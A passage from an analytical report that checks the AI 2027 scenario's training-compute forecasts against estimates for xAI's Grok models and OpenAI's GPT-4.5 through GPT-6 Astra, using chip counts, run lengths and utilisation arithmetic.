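Most of the discrepancy comes from rounding. The fleet grows 8.9x between Agent-0's training period and Agent-2's, from 600,000 to 5.3 million H100e. Agent-2 also trains for twelve months instead of eight, a factor of 1.5, and uses a slightly smaller share of the company's chips, a factor of 0.9. Together, these give 8.9 × 1.5 × 0.9 ≈ 12x. The ratio becomes 20x only because Dean rounded Agent-0's compute down from 1.5e27 and Agent-2's up from 1.8e28.

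Dean assumed twelvefold growth in 22 months, which is 0.59 OOMs, or 3.9x, a year. That is somewhat faster than Aschenbrenner's half an OOM a year and slower than Epoch's trend. A growth rate fitted to the published figures will be higher than the one Dean assumed.

The two forecasts differ far more in the level of compute than in its growth rate. The *Situational Awareness* path, which grows by half an order of magnitude a year from GPT-4, reaches about 3e26 FLOP at the end of May 2025, when Agent-0 in *AI 2027* is already at 1e27. By the end of March 2027 the path reaches 2.1e27 to 2.8e27 FLOP, and Agent-2 is seven to ten times higher. A real model could be well above the *Situational Awareness* path and still far below *AI 2027*. Some of the gap between the forecasts comes from what Dean counted as a training run.

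### A period's training budget

The figures in the table of training runs cover all the compute the company assigns to training during a period. A real company divides its training compute among its largest model, smaller models and failed runs.

Dean's estimate for 2024 puts OpenAI's largest pretraining run at only about a third of its training compute. He estimated that OpenAI had 2.5e27 FLOP for the year and assigned 40% of it, about 1e27, to training. But he thought the largest possible pretraining run was about 3e26 FLOP, from 100,000 H100s working for four months, because OpenAI's chips were spread over several suppliers' sites and he doubted that it could link enough of them for a larger one. He added reinforcement learning on another 100,000 H100s for two and a half months. Pretraining and reinforcement learning together use 650,000 of the 1.2 million chip-months in the training budget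 (40% of 250,000 chips for a year), so nearly half of the budget is used for neither.

If the largest pretraining run stayed at 30% of the budget, Agent-1's 4e27 would correspond to a run of about 1.2e27. The 30% is only illustrative, since Dean expected post-training to take a growing share. Still, someone who compares 4e27 with the largest single model of early 2026 could find a threefold shortfall even at a company that had followed the forecast exactly.

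Kokotajlo and colleagues write in *AI 2027* that OpenBrain trained Agent-0, one public model, with 1e27 FLOP. Taken literally, this is a claim about a single model, and it is fair to test it as one. Whether any company's total training compute reached that level is a separate question that may have a different answer. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, judged compute growth mostly on pace, with the largest training run a possible exception.

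Dean counted 16-bit operations throughout, and noted that 2e28 FLOP would be 4e28 in 8-bit arithmetic. An outside estimate that counts 8-bit operations therefore has to be halved before it is comparable with his figures.

### The data centres that could train a 1e28 model

In its chapter on late 2025, AI 2027 says that OpenBrain will be able to train a model with 1e28 FLOP once its new data centres are running. It calls this a thousand times more than GPT-4, although its own figure of 2e25 FLOP for GPT-4 makes it 500 times. The 1e28 figure describes capacity, and is not a forecast that someone would train a model of that size in late 2025 or early 2026. Agent-1, the model OpenBrain finishes around then, is trained with 4e27 FLOP.

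AI 2027 states in a footnote that the 1e28 FLOP run would take 150 days. In another, it describes the data centres as a network of campuses across the United States with 2.5 million H100e, 2 GW of power and $100 billion spent so far. If all 2.5 million H100e trained one model for 150 days at 30% utilisation, they would perform 9.7e27 FLOP, so the 1e28 figure is evidently based on the entire network. With the usual 40% assigned to training, the network would perform 3.9e27 FLOP in that time, which matches the figure for Agent-1.

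The supplement implies a smaller fleet than 2.5 million. For Agent-1's training period, it gives 9% of 18 million H100e, or 1.6 million. On LessWrong, romeo had written more cautiously that it would be very surprising if OpenAI did not have about a million by the end of 2025. The supplement's figure is the better one for testing the fleet forecast, because the training runs are based on it.

AI 2027 projects the first model trained with 1e28 FLOP for late 2026. Dean confirmed in the same discussion that this model is an early version of Agent-2, which reaches 2e28 FLOP in March 2027.

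### Informed estimates and guesses

Dean gave each section of the supplement a status label. He called the forecasts of chip production and companies' shares of compute uncertain but informed, but he called the division of compute within a company "a best guess not an informed forecast". The section on training runs is also labeled "informed", though its figures depend directly on that guess. If the leading company used 20% of its chips for training instead of 40%, Agent-1's training compute would be 2e27 FLOP, even if the fleet forecast were exactly right.

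His summary is more cautious than the labels. In it, he wrote that production and distribution were relatively independent of the *AI 2027* story, but that everything after them was far more conditional on the rapid progress the story describes.

romeo also described *AI 2027* as a modal forecast and not a median one. He meant a plausible course of events on the faster side of what the team expected, as opposed to the midpoint of its range. A shortfall against the later training runs would then be less of a surprise to the authors than to their readers. This is a weaker excuse for the chip supply, which Dean forecast largely without reference to the story.

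### Nesov on chip timing

Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong commenter, checked the training runs against Nvidia's release schedule. Blackwell, the generation after the H100, was only beginning to reach data centres in early 2025, and Rubin would follow a year and a half to two years later. Nesov concluded that no company could start training on Rubin before late 2026 and that 2027 was much more likely. Models finished in 2026 would therefore have to be trained on Blackwell.

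The site under construction for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, would draw about 1 GW and hold perhaps 500,000 Blackwell chips, or 1.25 million H100e. Nesov estimated that it could train a model with about 4e27 FLOP. With 2 GW, a company might reach at most 1e28 FLOP in late 2026. For late 2027, Nesov thought anything above a range of 1e28 to 4e28 FLOP very unlikely. The top of that range is Agent-4's total. Nesov also expected a plateau between late 2026 and late 2027, while companies waited for Rubin data centres.

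Dean, posting as romeo, replied that he agreed. He also expected Rubin to enter use in early 2027, and he put Agent-2 at 1e28 in late 2026. But their views differed more than it appears from the reply, because Nesov gave 1e28 as a ceiling, while Dean gave it as the expected path.

Nesov also suggested that companies might hold back some of their money for Rubin Ultra, which Nvidia planned to release about a year after Rubin, with twice as many processor dies per chip and twice as many chips per rack. Dean agreed, and said he had written the forecast before he knew of Rubin Ultra. But he did not expect companies to wait, because in the scenario automated research makes the need for chips too urgent by then.

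Rubin arrived roughly when both expected. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported that it brought in $20 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue in the quarter reported in November 2026. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, reported that Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month at the start of December, or about 72,000 processors. At Dean's assumed six H100e per processor, that is about 430,000 H100e a month for all of Nvidia's customers. Agent-2 requires one company to have an average of 5.3 million H100e over the year to March 2027. Unless shipments rise very steeply, any real counterpart to Agent-2 finished by then will have trained mostly on older chips, as Nesov argued.

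## xAI: Grok 3, Grok 4 and their successors

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026 and now runs as SpaceXAI, has been more open about its compute than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The FLOP totals for its Grok models are outside estimates, but Musk and his colleagues have given cluster sizes and rough compute ratios between successive models. These are enough to estimate the training compute of Grok 3 and Grok 4 fairly well. They have disclosed much less useful information about the 2026 models.

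### Grok 3

Epoch AI lists Grok 3, released on 17 February 2025, as the first model in its data above 1e26 FLOP, and estimates its training compute at 4.64e26 FLOP. According to *Compute-intensive models*, a table from Epoch's database, Epoch based this estimate on the training time on a cluster of 100,000 H100s and on xAI's statements that Grok 2 took more compute than GPT-4 and that Grok 3 took about 15 times as much as Grok 2.

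The two statements imply that Grok 3 used at least 15 × 2.1e25 ≈ 3.2e26 FLOP. Epoch estimates that Grok 2, released in August 2024, used 2.96e25 FLOP, a little more than GPT-4. Fifteen times that is 4.4e26 FLOP, which is close to the Grok 3 estimate but isn't an independent check, because Epoch based its Grok 2 figure partly on Grok 3.

The hardware is a better test. Epoch AI dates the first 100,000 H100s at Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, to 2 September 2024, which is 168 days before Grok 3 came out. At 40% utilisation:

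100,000 × 1e15 FLOP per second × 40% × 134 days ≈ 4.6e26 FLOP

So the estimate is feasible, but only if xAI started training almost as soon as the cluster was running and needed little more than a month for everything else. A three-month run would come to 3.1e26. According to R&D World, Musk also described the step from Grok 2 to Grok 3 more loosely as an order of magnitude, which gives 3.0e26. A range of 3e26 to 5e26 is probably the fairest summary, though Epoch's "Confident" label allows for a much wider one.

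### Grok 4

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Epoch AI estimates about 5e26 FLOP, and in the second half of 2026 it still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

xAI's launch announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), described reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. A launch slide showed Grok 4 with the same amount of pretraining as Grok 3 and, on a literal reading, about as much reinforcement learning as pretraining. If the slide measures FLOP, Grok 4's total is twice Grok 3's 4.64e26, or 9.3e26, which is nearly double Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. Epoch's estimates for the two models differ by only about 4e25, which would mean that reinforcement learning used less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining.

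The most likely explanation is that xAI was comparing chip time. During reinforcement learning, a model spends most of its time generating long answers one token at a time, which uses the chips inefficiently. Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 15 to 35% for pretraining and 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning when it converts FLOP into dollars. The same number of chip-hours therefore yields fewer FLOP in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. The table shows Grok 4's total training compute under three readings of the claim and two values for pretraining compute.

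| Pretraining (FLOP) | Equal FLOP | Equal chip time, half the utilisation | Equal chip time, a fifth of the utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6e26 | 9.3e26 | 7.0e26 | 5.6e26 |
| 3.1e26 | 6.2e26 | 4.7e26 | 3.7e26 |

xAI's claims are compatible with any total from about 4e26 to 9e26, but a total of 5e26 requires either a smaller Grok 3 than Epoch estimates or very inefficient reinforcement learning.

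The top of that range is unlikely because only 142 days passed between the two releases. If 200,000 H100s had done nothing but reinforcement learning throughout that time, at the 20% utilisation that Epoch treats as the upper end, they would have performed 4.9e26 FLOP. Matching a pretraining run of 4.6e26 FLOP would have taken almost all of that. SiliconANGLE (2025) also reported that, according to xAI, the cluster passed 200,000 GPUs only in May.

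Epoch AI also estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and $490 million. At its peak 16-bit rate, an H100 would perform 8.9e26 FLOP in that many hours, so the estimate of 5e26 FLOP for total training compute implies a utilisation of 56%. That is too high for pretraining, let alone for a run with a lot of reinforcement learning. In 8-bit arithmetic, utilisation would be an ordinary 28%. Either xAI did much of the training in 8-bit, or one of the two estimates is wrong. Epoch warns that both depend largely on xAI's often vague public statements.

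### The claim of 1e27 or more

Much higher figures for Grok 4 have circulated, some as high as 4e27 to 6e27 FLOP. They probably go back to the launch event, where Musk said that training had grown by an order of magnitude from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and by another from Grok 3 to Grok 4. R&D World quoted him as saying, "It's 100 times more training than Grok 2," which would be 3e27 FLOP. The newsletter article *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* likewise reported that Grok 4 took over ten times the processing power of the previous version, which would be at least 4.6e27 FLOP.

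xAI's written announcement mentions the order of magnitude in a passage about reinforcement learning. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported it that way too: ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning as for Grok 3. That is a far smaller claim. Suppose reinforcement learning was a tenth of the size of pretraining for Grok 3 and equal to it for Grok 4. The reinforcement learning has grown tenfold, but the total has gone from 1.1 to 2.0 times the pretraining run, an increase of about 1.8x.

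Colossus was also too small for the higher figures. It had 100,000 H100s from September 2024 and 200,000 from the day Grok 3 came out, so at 40% utilisation the whole cluster could have performed about 1.6e27 FLOP by the launch of Grok 4. That total includes Grok 3, Grok 4, failed runs, experiments and any use of the cluster to serve users. Running everything in 8-bit would raise the maximum to about 3.1e27 FLOP, so even Musk's factor of 100 would have required every chip on every day. Figures of 4e27 FLOP and above are impossible under any reasonable assumption about this cluster.

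A total of 1e27 FLOP is harder to rule out, since it is only slightly more than the most generous reading of the launch slide. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* called that figure dubious and noted that other estimates were closer to 1e26, lower than Epoch's. In the same article, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, said that a run of 1e27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs and probably more, and that he didn't expect a pretraining run of that size until 2027. Colossus had just 200,000, and only for the last few months.

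### What xAI trained in 2026

Grok 5 should have shown whether xAI could train a model with more than 1e27 FLOP. Musk said in 2025 that training would begin that September at Colossus 2, the company's second and larger site, according to Particle.news' *Musk Unveils Colossus 2, a Gigawatt-Scale xAI Supercomputer to Train Grok 5*. SemiAnalysis thought early 2026 was a more realistic date for full-scale training there. The planned release slipped from the end of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. In May 2026, SpaceX's prospectus for its stock market listing, quoted in Willison (2026), described Grok 5 as "currently being trained at COLOSSUS II".

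Grok 5 was still unreleased in early December, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). On 10 November Musk had guessed that it needed another two or three months, which would mean a release in January or February 2027, about a year behind the first-quarter plan. A software overhaul may have contributed to the delay. Musk said his engineers had spent six to eight months rewriting the company's training, reinforcement learning and inference code from scratch.

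Musk has announced model sizes only in parameters. In November 2025 he said Grok 5 would have 6 trillion, twice as many as the base model of Grok 3 and Grok 4. In April 2026 he said Colossus 2 was training seven models at once. A copy of the post in Band Protocol's *Elon Musk SpaceXAI Colossus 2* lists them as an image and video model, two models of 1 trillion parameters, two of 1.5 trillion, one of 6 trillion and one of 10 trillion. He has not said which of the last two will become Grok 5.

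The models that did come out were smaller. IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) reported that Grok 4.5 is built on V9, a base model with 1.5 trillion parameters, and had extra training on data from the coding assistant Cursor. Musk's April roadmap scheduled it for late May, according to ITPUB's *Musk Claims Grok 5 Is AGI as xAI Unveils Two Trillion‑Parameter Models*, but it launched on 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). Several versions of Grok 4.8 were in beta testing in December.

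### A range for Grok 4.5 and Grok 5

No training compute estimate is public for any of these models, so compute can only be estimated by multiplying the number of chips by training time. The company said it used "tens of thousands" of Nvidia GB300s for Grok 4.5, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5*. Machine Heart's *Cursor Unveils 1.5‑Trillion‑Parameter Model Trained on 100K GPUs After Musk's Acquisition* reports more than 100,000 GPUs for a Cursor model of the same size, which may or may not be the same base model. For Grok 5, Musk said that pretraining the 10-trillion-parameter model would take about two months, according to the blogger alby13 (2026). R&D World repeated a rumour of more than 200,000 GPUs. ITPUB lists 550,000 for the whole site, but the seven models had to share them, and SpaceX rents part of the site's capacity to Anthropic.

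The table counts each of these chips as 2.5 H100e. The chip counts and run lengths are guesses around those reports.

| Case | Chips | H100e | Length | Utilisation | Pretraining (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, low | 20,000 | 50,000 | 2 months | 30% | 8e25 |
| Grok 4.5, high | 100,000 | 250,000 | 3 months | 40% | 8e26 |
| Grok 5, low | 100,000 | 250,000 | 2 months | 30% | 4e26 |
| Grok 5, middle | 200,000 | 500,000 | 3 months | 40% | 1.6e27 |
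| Grok 5, high | 300,000 | 750,000 | 4 months | 40% | 3.1e27 |

Reinforcement learning would come on top. If it took as much chip time as pretraining at half the utilisation, it would add another 50%.

The high case for Grok 5, 3.1e27 FLOP, looks unlikely. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated how many GPT-4-sized runs the largest data centre of the time could complete in a month, and expected Colossus 2 to more than double that number by the end of 2026. More than 40 such runs a month is at least 8.4e26 FLOP, so the high case could take the entire site nearly four months. Pretraining compute between 1e27 and 2e27 FLOP seems most likely, but the evidence would support a figure several times lower.

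The parameter counts don't narrow this down. If a 10-trillion-parameter model used an eighth of its parameters for each token and trained on 36 trillion tokens, pretraining would take 6 × 1.25e12 × 3.6e13 ≈ 2.7e26 FLOP, which is less than Grok 4. alby13 described the step from Grok 4.20, an earlier 2026 model with 0.5 trillion parameters, to 10 trillion as a 20-fold increase, which is correct for size but is weak evidence about compute. The parameter counts are also uncertain. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts* lists Grok 4 at 1.7 trillion parameters, while Musk's comparison implies 3 trillion.

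Grok 4.5 is more surprising, because most of the estimated range for its training compute is below Grok 4's. xAI may have trained its new flagship with less compute than the old one, even though it released the new model a year later and had a much larger site available.

### Compute without a clear lead

At launch, xAI reported that Grok 4 scored 15.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, against about 8.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. But a few months later, the publication Transformer wrote that Grok 4 had not been judged markedly better than smaller models such as Claude Opus 4 or OpenAI's GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4 was trained with 1.5e26 FLOP, less than a third of its estimate for Grok 4.

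Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result", and that spending money is easier than developing better algorithms. The available figures are consistent with this, but they are weak evidence. Epoch rates its Claude Opus 4 estimate as speculative, and GPT-5 came out after Grok 4, so OpenAI had slightly longer to improve its methods. A threefold advantage in compute also equals only about a year of growth, or less, at the historical rate, and a rival with better training methods could plausibly make up that difference.

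In November 2026, Musk said that Grok 4.8 could not beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but that he expected Grok 5 to do so.

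## OpenAI: from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 and GPT-6

In August 2025, while xAI was scaling up, OpenAI released a new flagship, GPT-5, that probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out that February. The best estimates put GPT-5's training compute at about a quarter of GPT-4.5's. OpenAI returned to larger runs in 2026. Its statements about those runs cover chips and sites but not FLOP, so the FLOP figures all come from outsiders.

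### GPT-4o and GPT-4.5

In its mid-2025 list of large models, Epoch AI estimated training compute at 3.8e25 FLOP for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and 6.4e25 FLOP for GPT-4.5. It inferred both figures from benchmark scores, and the average error of that method gives a range of 1.7e25 to 8.4e25 FLOP for GPT-4o. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI used a range of 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP for GPT-4o, so the model probably took 0.5 to 2.5 times as much compute as GPT-4.

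The same spending analysis uses a different method for GPT-4.5. It estimates the number of H100s and the length of the run, because Epoch thought it knew more about the cluster and the schedule than about the FLOP. Epoch based the chip count on satellite images of Microsoft's data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and on an outside estimate. It thinks the run lasted from May to September 2024. The table converts Epoch's ranges into FLOP, assuming 40% utilisation. The middle row uses the geometric mean of each range.

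| Case | H100s | Days | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40,000 | 90 | 1.2e26 |
| Middle | 63,000 | 122 | 2.7e26 |
| High | 100,000 | 165 | 5.7e26 |

At 30% utilisation the middle case falls to 2.0e26, close to the 2.1e26 in Epoch's later table. The benchmark figure of 6.4e25 is hard to reconcile with this hardware, because even the smallest cluster in Epoch's range would have reached it in 46 days, about half the length of the shortest run Epoch considers likely.

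The benchmark-based estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute may have come out so low because the model gained less performance per FLOP than the efficient models on Epoch's curve. The curve is also least reliable at the top, where scores flatten out and a small difference in score can correspond to a large difference in compute.

*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, found that GPT-4.5 did about as well as its compute predicted, or slightly better. The post estimated the relationship between compute and scores from Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models of 2024, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months, so its methods had little time to improve and most of the difference between the models comes from scale. tmychow then applied this relationship to GPT-4 to predict GPT-4.5's scores, assuming that GPT-4.5 had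 ten times as much pretraining compute.

The two comparisons are compatible because they have different starting points. tmychow started from GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022, while Epoch based its curve on models at least as efficient as Llama 3. GPT-4.5 could have made all the gains expected from ten times the compute and still have missed some of the improvement in methods since 2022. That is probably what happened, and it makes the cluster estimate the better of the two.

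The cluster estimate may be too low. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that the compute for GPT-4.5 "was not available as part of one cluster" and that the team had to train across several. The online notes *GPT 4.5* quote him from a discussion that OpenAI published. If the other clusters were outside Goodyear and contributed much of the compute, Epoch counted too few chips. The evidence doesn't support an estimate more precise than a few times 1e26.

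### Reconstructing the estimate for GPT-5

Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at about 5e25 FLOP in total. The inputs are roughly 100 billion active parameters and at least 30 trillion tokens. OpenAI has confirmed neither. The standard rule gives a minimum for pretraining:

6 × 1e11 parameters × 3e13 tokens = 1.8e25 FLOP

The rest of the compute would have to come from more tokens or a lot of reinforcement learning. The table shows how much reinforcement learning would be needed to reach a total of 5e25 at each of three token counts. The second and third counts are illustrative.

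| Training tokens | Pretraining (FLOP) | Reinforcement learning (FLOP) | Ratio to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 trillion | 1.8e25 | 3.2e25 | 1.8 |
| 50 trillion | 3.0e25 | 2.0e25 | 0.7 |
| 80 trillion | 4.8e25 | 0.2e25 | 0.04 |

All three are possible, so an estimate of the total is no guide to how OpenAI divided it.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 5e25 FLOP to train, about 2.4 times as much as GPT-4's 2.1e25. Epoch's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the usual increase from one whole-numbered GPT to the next at around 100x. Transformer calculated that another such increase would have taken GPT-5 to 1e27 FLOP in pretraining alone, 20 times Epoch's estimate for the whole model. That figure is low, since 100 times GPT-4's compute is 2.1e27 FLOP. A model with 100 billion active parameters would need about 1,700 trillion tokens to use 1e27 FLOP, so a GPT-5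 trained with that much compute would also have had to be much larger.

Epoch considers it very likely that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, but this conclusion depends on the cluster estimate. Against the older benchmark figure of 6.4e25, GPT-5 would have used only about a fifth less compute, a difference well within the error of either number.

The decline from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 also depends on how training compute is defined. A developer can use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, and Epoch asks whether the larger model's compute should then count towards the smaller one's total. The usual convention is to exclude it. If GPT-4.5 wrote some of GPT-5's training data, counting all of GPT-4.5's compute would raise GPT-5's total from 5e25 to about 2.6e26 FLOP and turn the decline into an increase.

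In late 2025, SemiAnalysis went further, reporting that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run and broadly deployed the result as a new frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024. GPT-4.5 was a full-scale run, so the claim depends on not counting it as "broadly deployed". It might not count because it was so expensive to use. According to *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times its prices for GPT-4o.

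The report is consistent with a GPT-5 built on a new but smaller base model. GPT-5 could also have been built on GPT-4o or a close relative, as Epoch presumes the early reasoning models were. Epoch counts a base model and its later versions as one run. By that count, if OpenAI did reuse the base, most of what it sold for a year and a half came from a single large run.

### Why OpenAI chose a smaller run

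OpenAI hasn't explained the decision in detail. The usual account, from Epoch and people who spoke to Transformer, starts with the returns from post-training.

According to Epoch AI, most language models before September 2024 used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then the techniques behind reasoning models made extra post-training compute much more useful. Tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and cost far less because the starting amount was small. Epoch estimates that the new techniques allowed a developer to cut pretraining about tenfold with no loss of performance. For example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could perform as well as an earlier one with $200 million of pretraining and the same post-training. Epoch bases the tenfold figure on limited data, and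 the saving varies by benchmark.

OpenAI had already started to exploit this. It increased the compute for reinforcement learning about tenfold between o1, its first reasoning model, and o3, which came out about four months after the full release of o1. Such an increase adds little to total training compute at first. Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning for OpenAI's early reasoning models took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train their base models. If the figure for o1 was 1%, a tenfold increase would bring o3 to 10% and raise the combined total for the base model and reinforcement learning by only 9%. A second tenfold increase would make reinforcement learning as large as pretraining and nearly double the total, and a third would bring the total to 11 times the compute of the pretraining run.

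For about a year, OpenAI could improve its models quickly while total training compute barely grew. Epoch expected that to end soon, because post-training compute was growing by as much as tenfold every four months and would itself become expensive.

This explains how OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new post-training to GPT-4.5. Epoch argues that reinforcement learning is slower and more expensive to develop on a large model. Each attempt at a task costs more to generate, and researchers need many trial runs to learn what works. They also need suitable tasks, which take time to write. Epoch mentions the cost of serving a large model as another possible reason but gives it less weight, because OpenAI could have used a large model to train a smaller, cheaper one.

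OpenAI was also short of chips. Josh You of Epoch estimated for Transformer that the company had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would have occupied around half of them for three months. He called that "pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI needed the chips for its users and for experiments. If those 250,000 GPUs had all been H100s, they would have performed 7.8e26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, somewhat less than 1e27. A hundredfold increase over GPT-4 would have taken about 800,000 H100s for the same 90 days, more than OpenAI had. Josh You also pointed out that a hundredfold step every two years needs capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considered unrealistic. A step every three years would need nearly fivefold annual growth.

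OpenAI's own staff put less emphasis on a shortage of chips. Weights & Biases, a machine-learning software company, summarised a discussion in which the GPT-4.5 team looked back on the project. One team member said OpenAI was "no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce", and Weights & Biases identified good training data as the new bottleneck. If that is right, a much larger pretraining run in 2025 might have been poor value even with enough chips. Both accounts could be true, since a company can have enough chips to use up its best data but too few to spare for a run ten times the size. But OpenAI went back to bigger pretraining once its new data centre opened, which suggests chips mattered more than the team member's remark implies.

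Finally, OpenAI was in a hurry. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and You believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Customers had been waiting for GPT-5 since late 2023, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at it that wasn't good enough to get the name. A new pretraining run would have taken months before post-training could begin, while a smaller model with much more reinforcement learning could be ready by the summer.

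The returns from post-training are the most important of these reasons. Without them, OpenAI could have released at best a modest improvement on GPT-4.5 in August 2025, however scarce its chips were. Even so, Epoch thinks OpenAI used more total compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

Epoch predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would need much more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. It argued that post-training would no longer take so little compute and that OpenAI was about to receive far more chips, many of them at Stargate, its data-centre project in Abilene, Texas. It also said that shortages of pretraining data or reinforcement-learning tasks might limit training.

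GPT-5.5 was the first model linked to the new site. CalcSnippets' *OpenAI's 10GW Compute Push Is the Kind of Infrastructure Story*, a secondhand account of an April 2026 OpenAI update, reports that OpenAI trained the model in Abilene on Nvidia GB200 systems. The source is weak, but the claim is plausible. In March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a conference that the company was using the first Abilene site to train what he thought would be the best model in the world. The timeline *GPT 6* takes this to mean GPT-6, though he could equally have meant GPT-5.5, which came first.

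OpenAI later described GPT-6 Astra as its first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, which implies that GPT-5.5 used roughly 100,000 at most. At 2.5 H100e per GB200, 100,000 GB200s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation would perform 7.8e26 FLOP, or 1.6e27 in 8-bit arithmetic. The lower limit is much less clear. About 27,000 GB200s would match GPT-4.5's 2.1e26 FLOP in the same time. That is few for a site built to train frontier models, so GPT-5.5 may well have ended the pause.

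Even less evidence is available for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship before Astra. *Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Aidan Clark compared the two models at the Astra launch, based on tests that the company runs during pretraining. Clark said that capabilities jumped more from Sol to Astra than in the previous jump to Sol. This weakly suggests that pretraining also improved somewhat with Sol, but the improvement could have come from better data or methods, or from training GPT-5.5's base model for longer. The ceiling of 100,000 GPUs applies to Sol too.

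### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and disclosed more about its hardware. Clark called it the company's largest-scale training run and the first to use more than 100,000 chips for pretraining. Franzen gives the unit as "DBUs", apparently a typo for "GPUs". In *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, the Chinese journalist 吕 (2026) reported the same statement with "GPUs" and also specified pretraining. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) places the chips at the Stargate site in Texas. All three reports draw on one company briefing, so they confirm that OpenAI made the claim but don't independently verify it.

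In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman repeated the figure of more than 100,000 GPUs. Asked whether Astra had a new pretraining run and how large it was, he said OpenAI was not discussing internal details or architecture. Other OpenAI statements make a new base model likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits "big bets" on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and OpenAI's developer page gives the model a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026. Clark's remark about pretraining is stronger evidence than the cutoff, because a developer can move a cutoff by training an old model further.

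Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified the chips as Grace Blackwell, the family that includes the GB200. The body of PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) quotes his figure as more than 100,000 "server racks", but the 100,000 must be GPUs, which would fill about 1,400 racks. Each of these racks holds 72 GPUs, so 100,000 racks would contain 7.2 million GPUs, or 18 million H100e, which is as many as Dean expected the entire world to have at the end of 2025.

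The number of chips is therefore fairly well established, but the length of the run, the utilisation and the number format are guesses. The table again counts each chip as 2.5 H100e.

| Case | Chips | Length | Utilisation | FLOP in 16-bit | FLOP in 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100,000 | 2 months | 30% | 3.9e26 | 7.8e26 |
| Middle | 100,000 | 3 months | 40% | 7.8e26 | 1.6e27 |
| High | 150,000 | 4 months | 40% | 1.6e27 | 3.1e27 |

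Reinforcement learning comes on top, and by 2026 it could have been a large addition.

Epoch's prediction almost certainly came true. Even at 30% utilisation, pretraining Astra on 100,000 of these chips would have passed GPT-4.5's 2.1e26 FLOP in about a month. Reaching the highest estimate for GPT-4.5, 5.7e26 FLOP, would have taken about three months, which is an ordinary length for a pretraining run. Clark's description of Astra as OpenAI's largest run also suggests that it used more compute than GPT-4.5.

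You had told Transformer that he did not expect a new pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 chips would take 116 days to reach that total in 16-bit arithmetic, or 58 days in 8-bit. Astra may therefore have passed 1e27 FLOP a few months earlier than he expected, or stopped just short of it.

The middle case in 16-bit is about 16 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-5 and 37 times the figure for GPT-4. On that estimate, GPT-6, like GPT-5, fell short of a hundredfold increase over GPT-4, even though it came three and a half years after GPT-4. OpenAI's next model could reach that mark. Huang said that 400,000 GPUs were coming online for what follows Astra, according to PC Gamer. If OpenAI used all of them for one three-month run, at 2.5 H100e each and 40% utilisation, they would perform 3.1e27 FLOP in 16-bit, nearly 150 times the figure for GPT-4. OpenAI is unlikely to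 commit them all to training, however, because it also has users to serve.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

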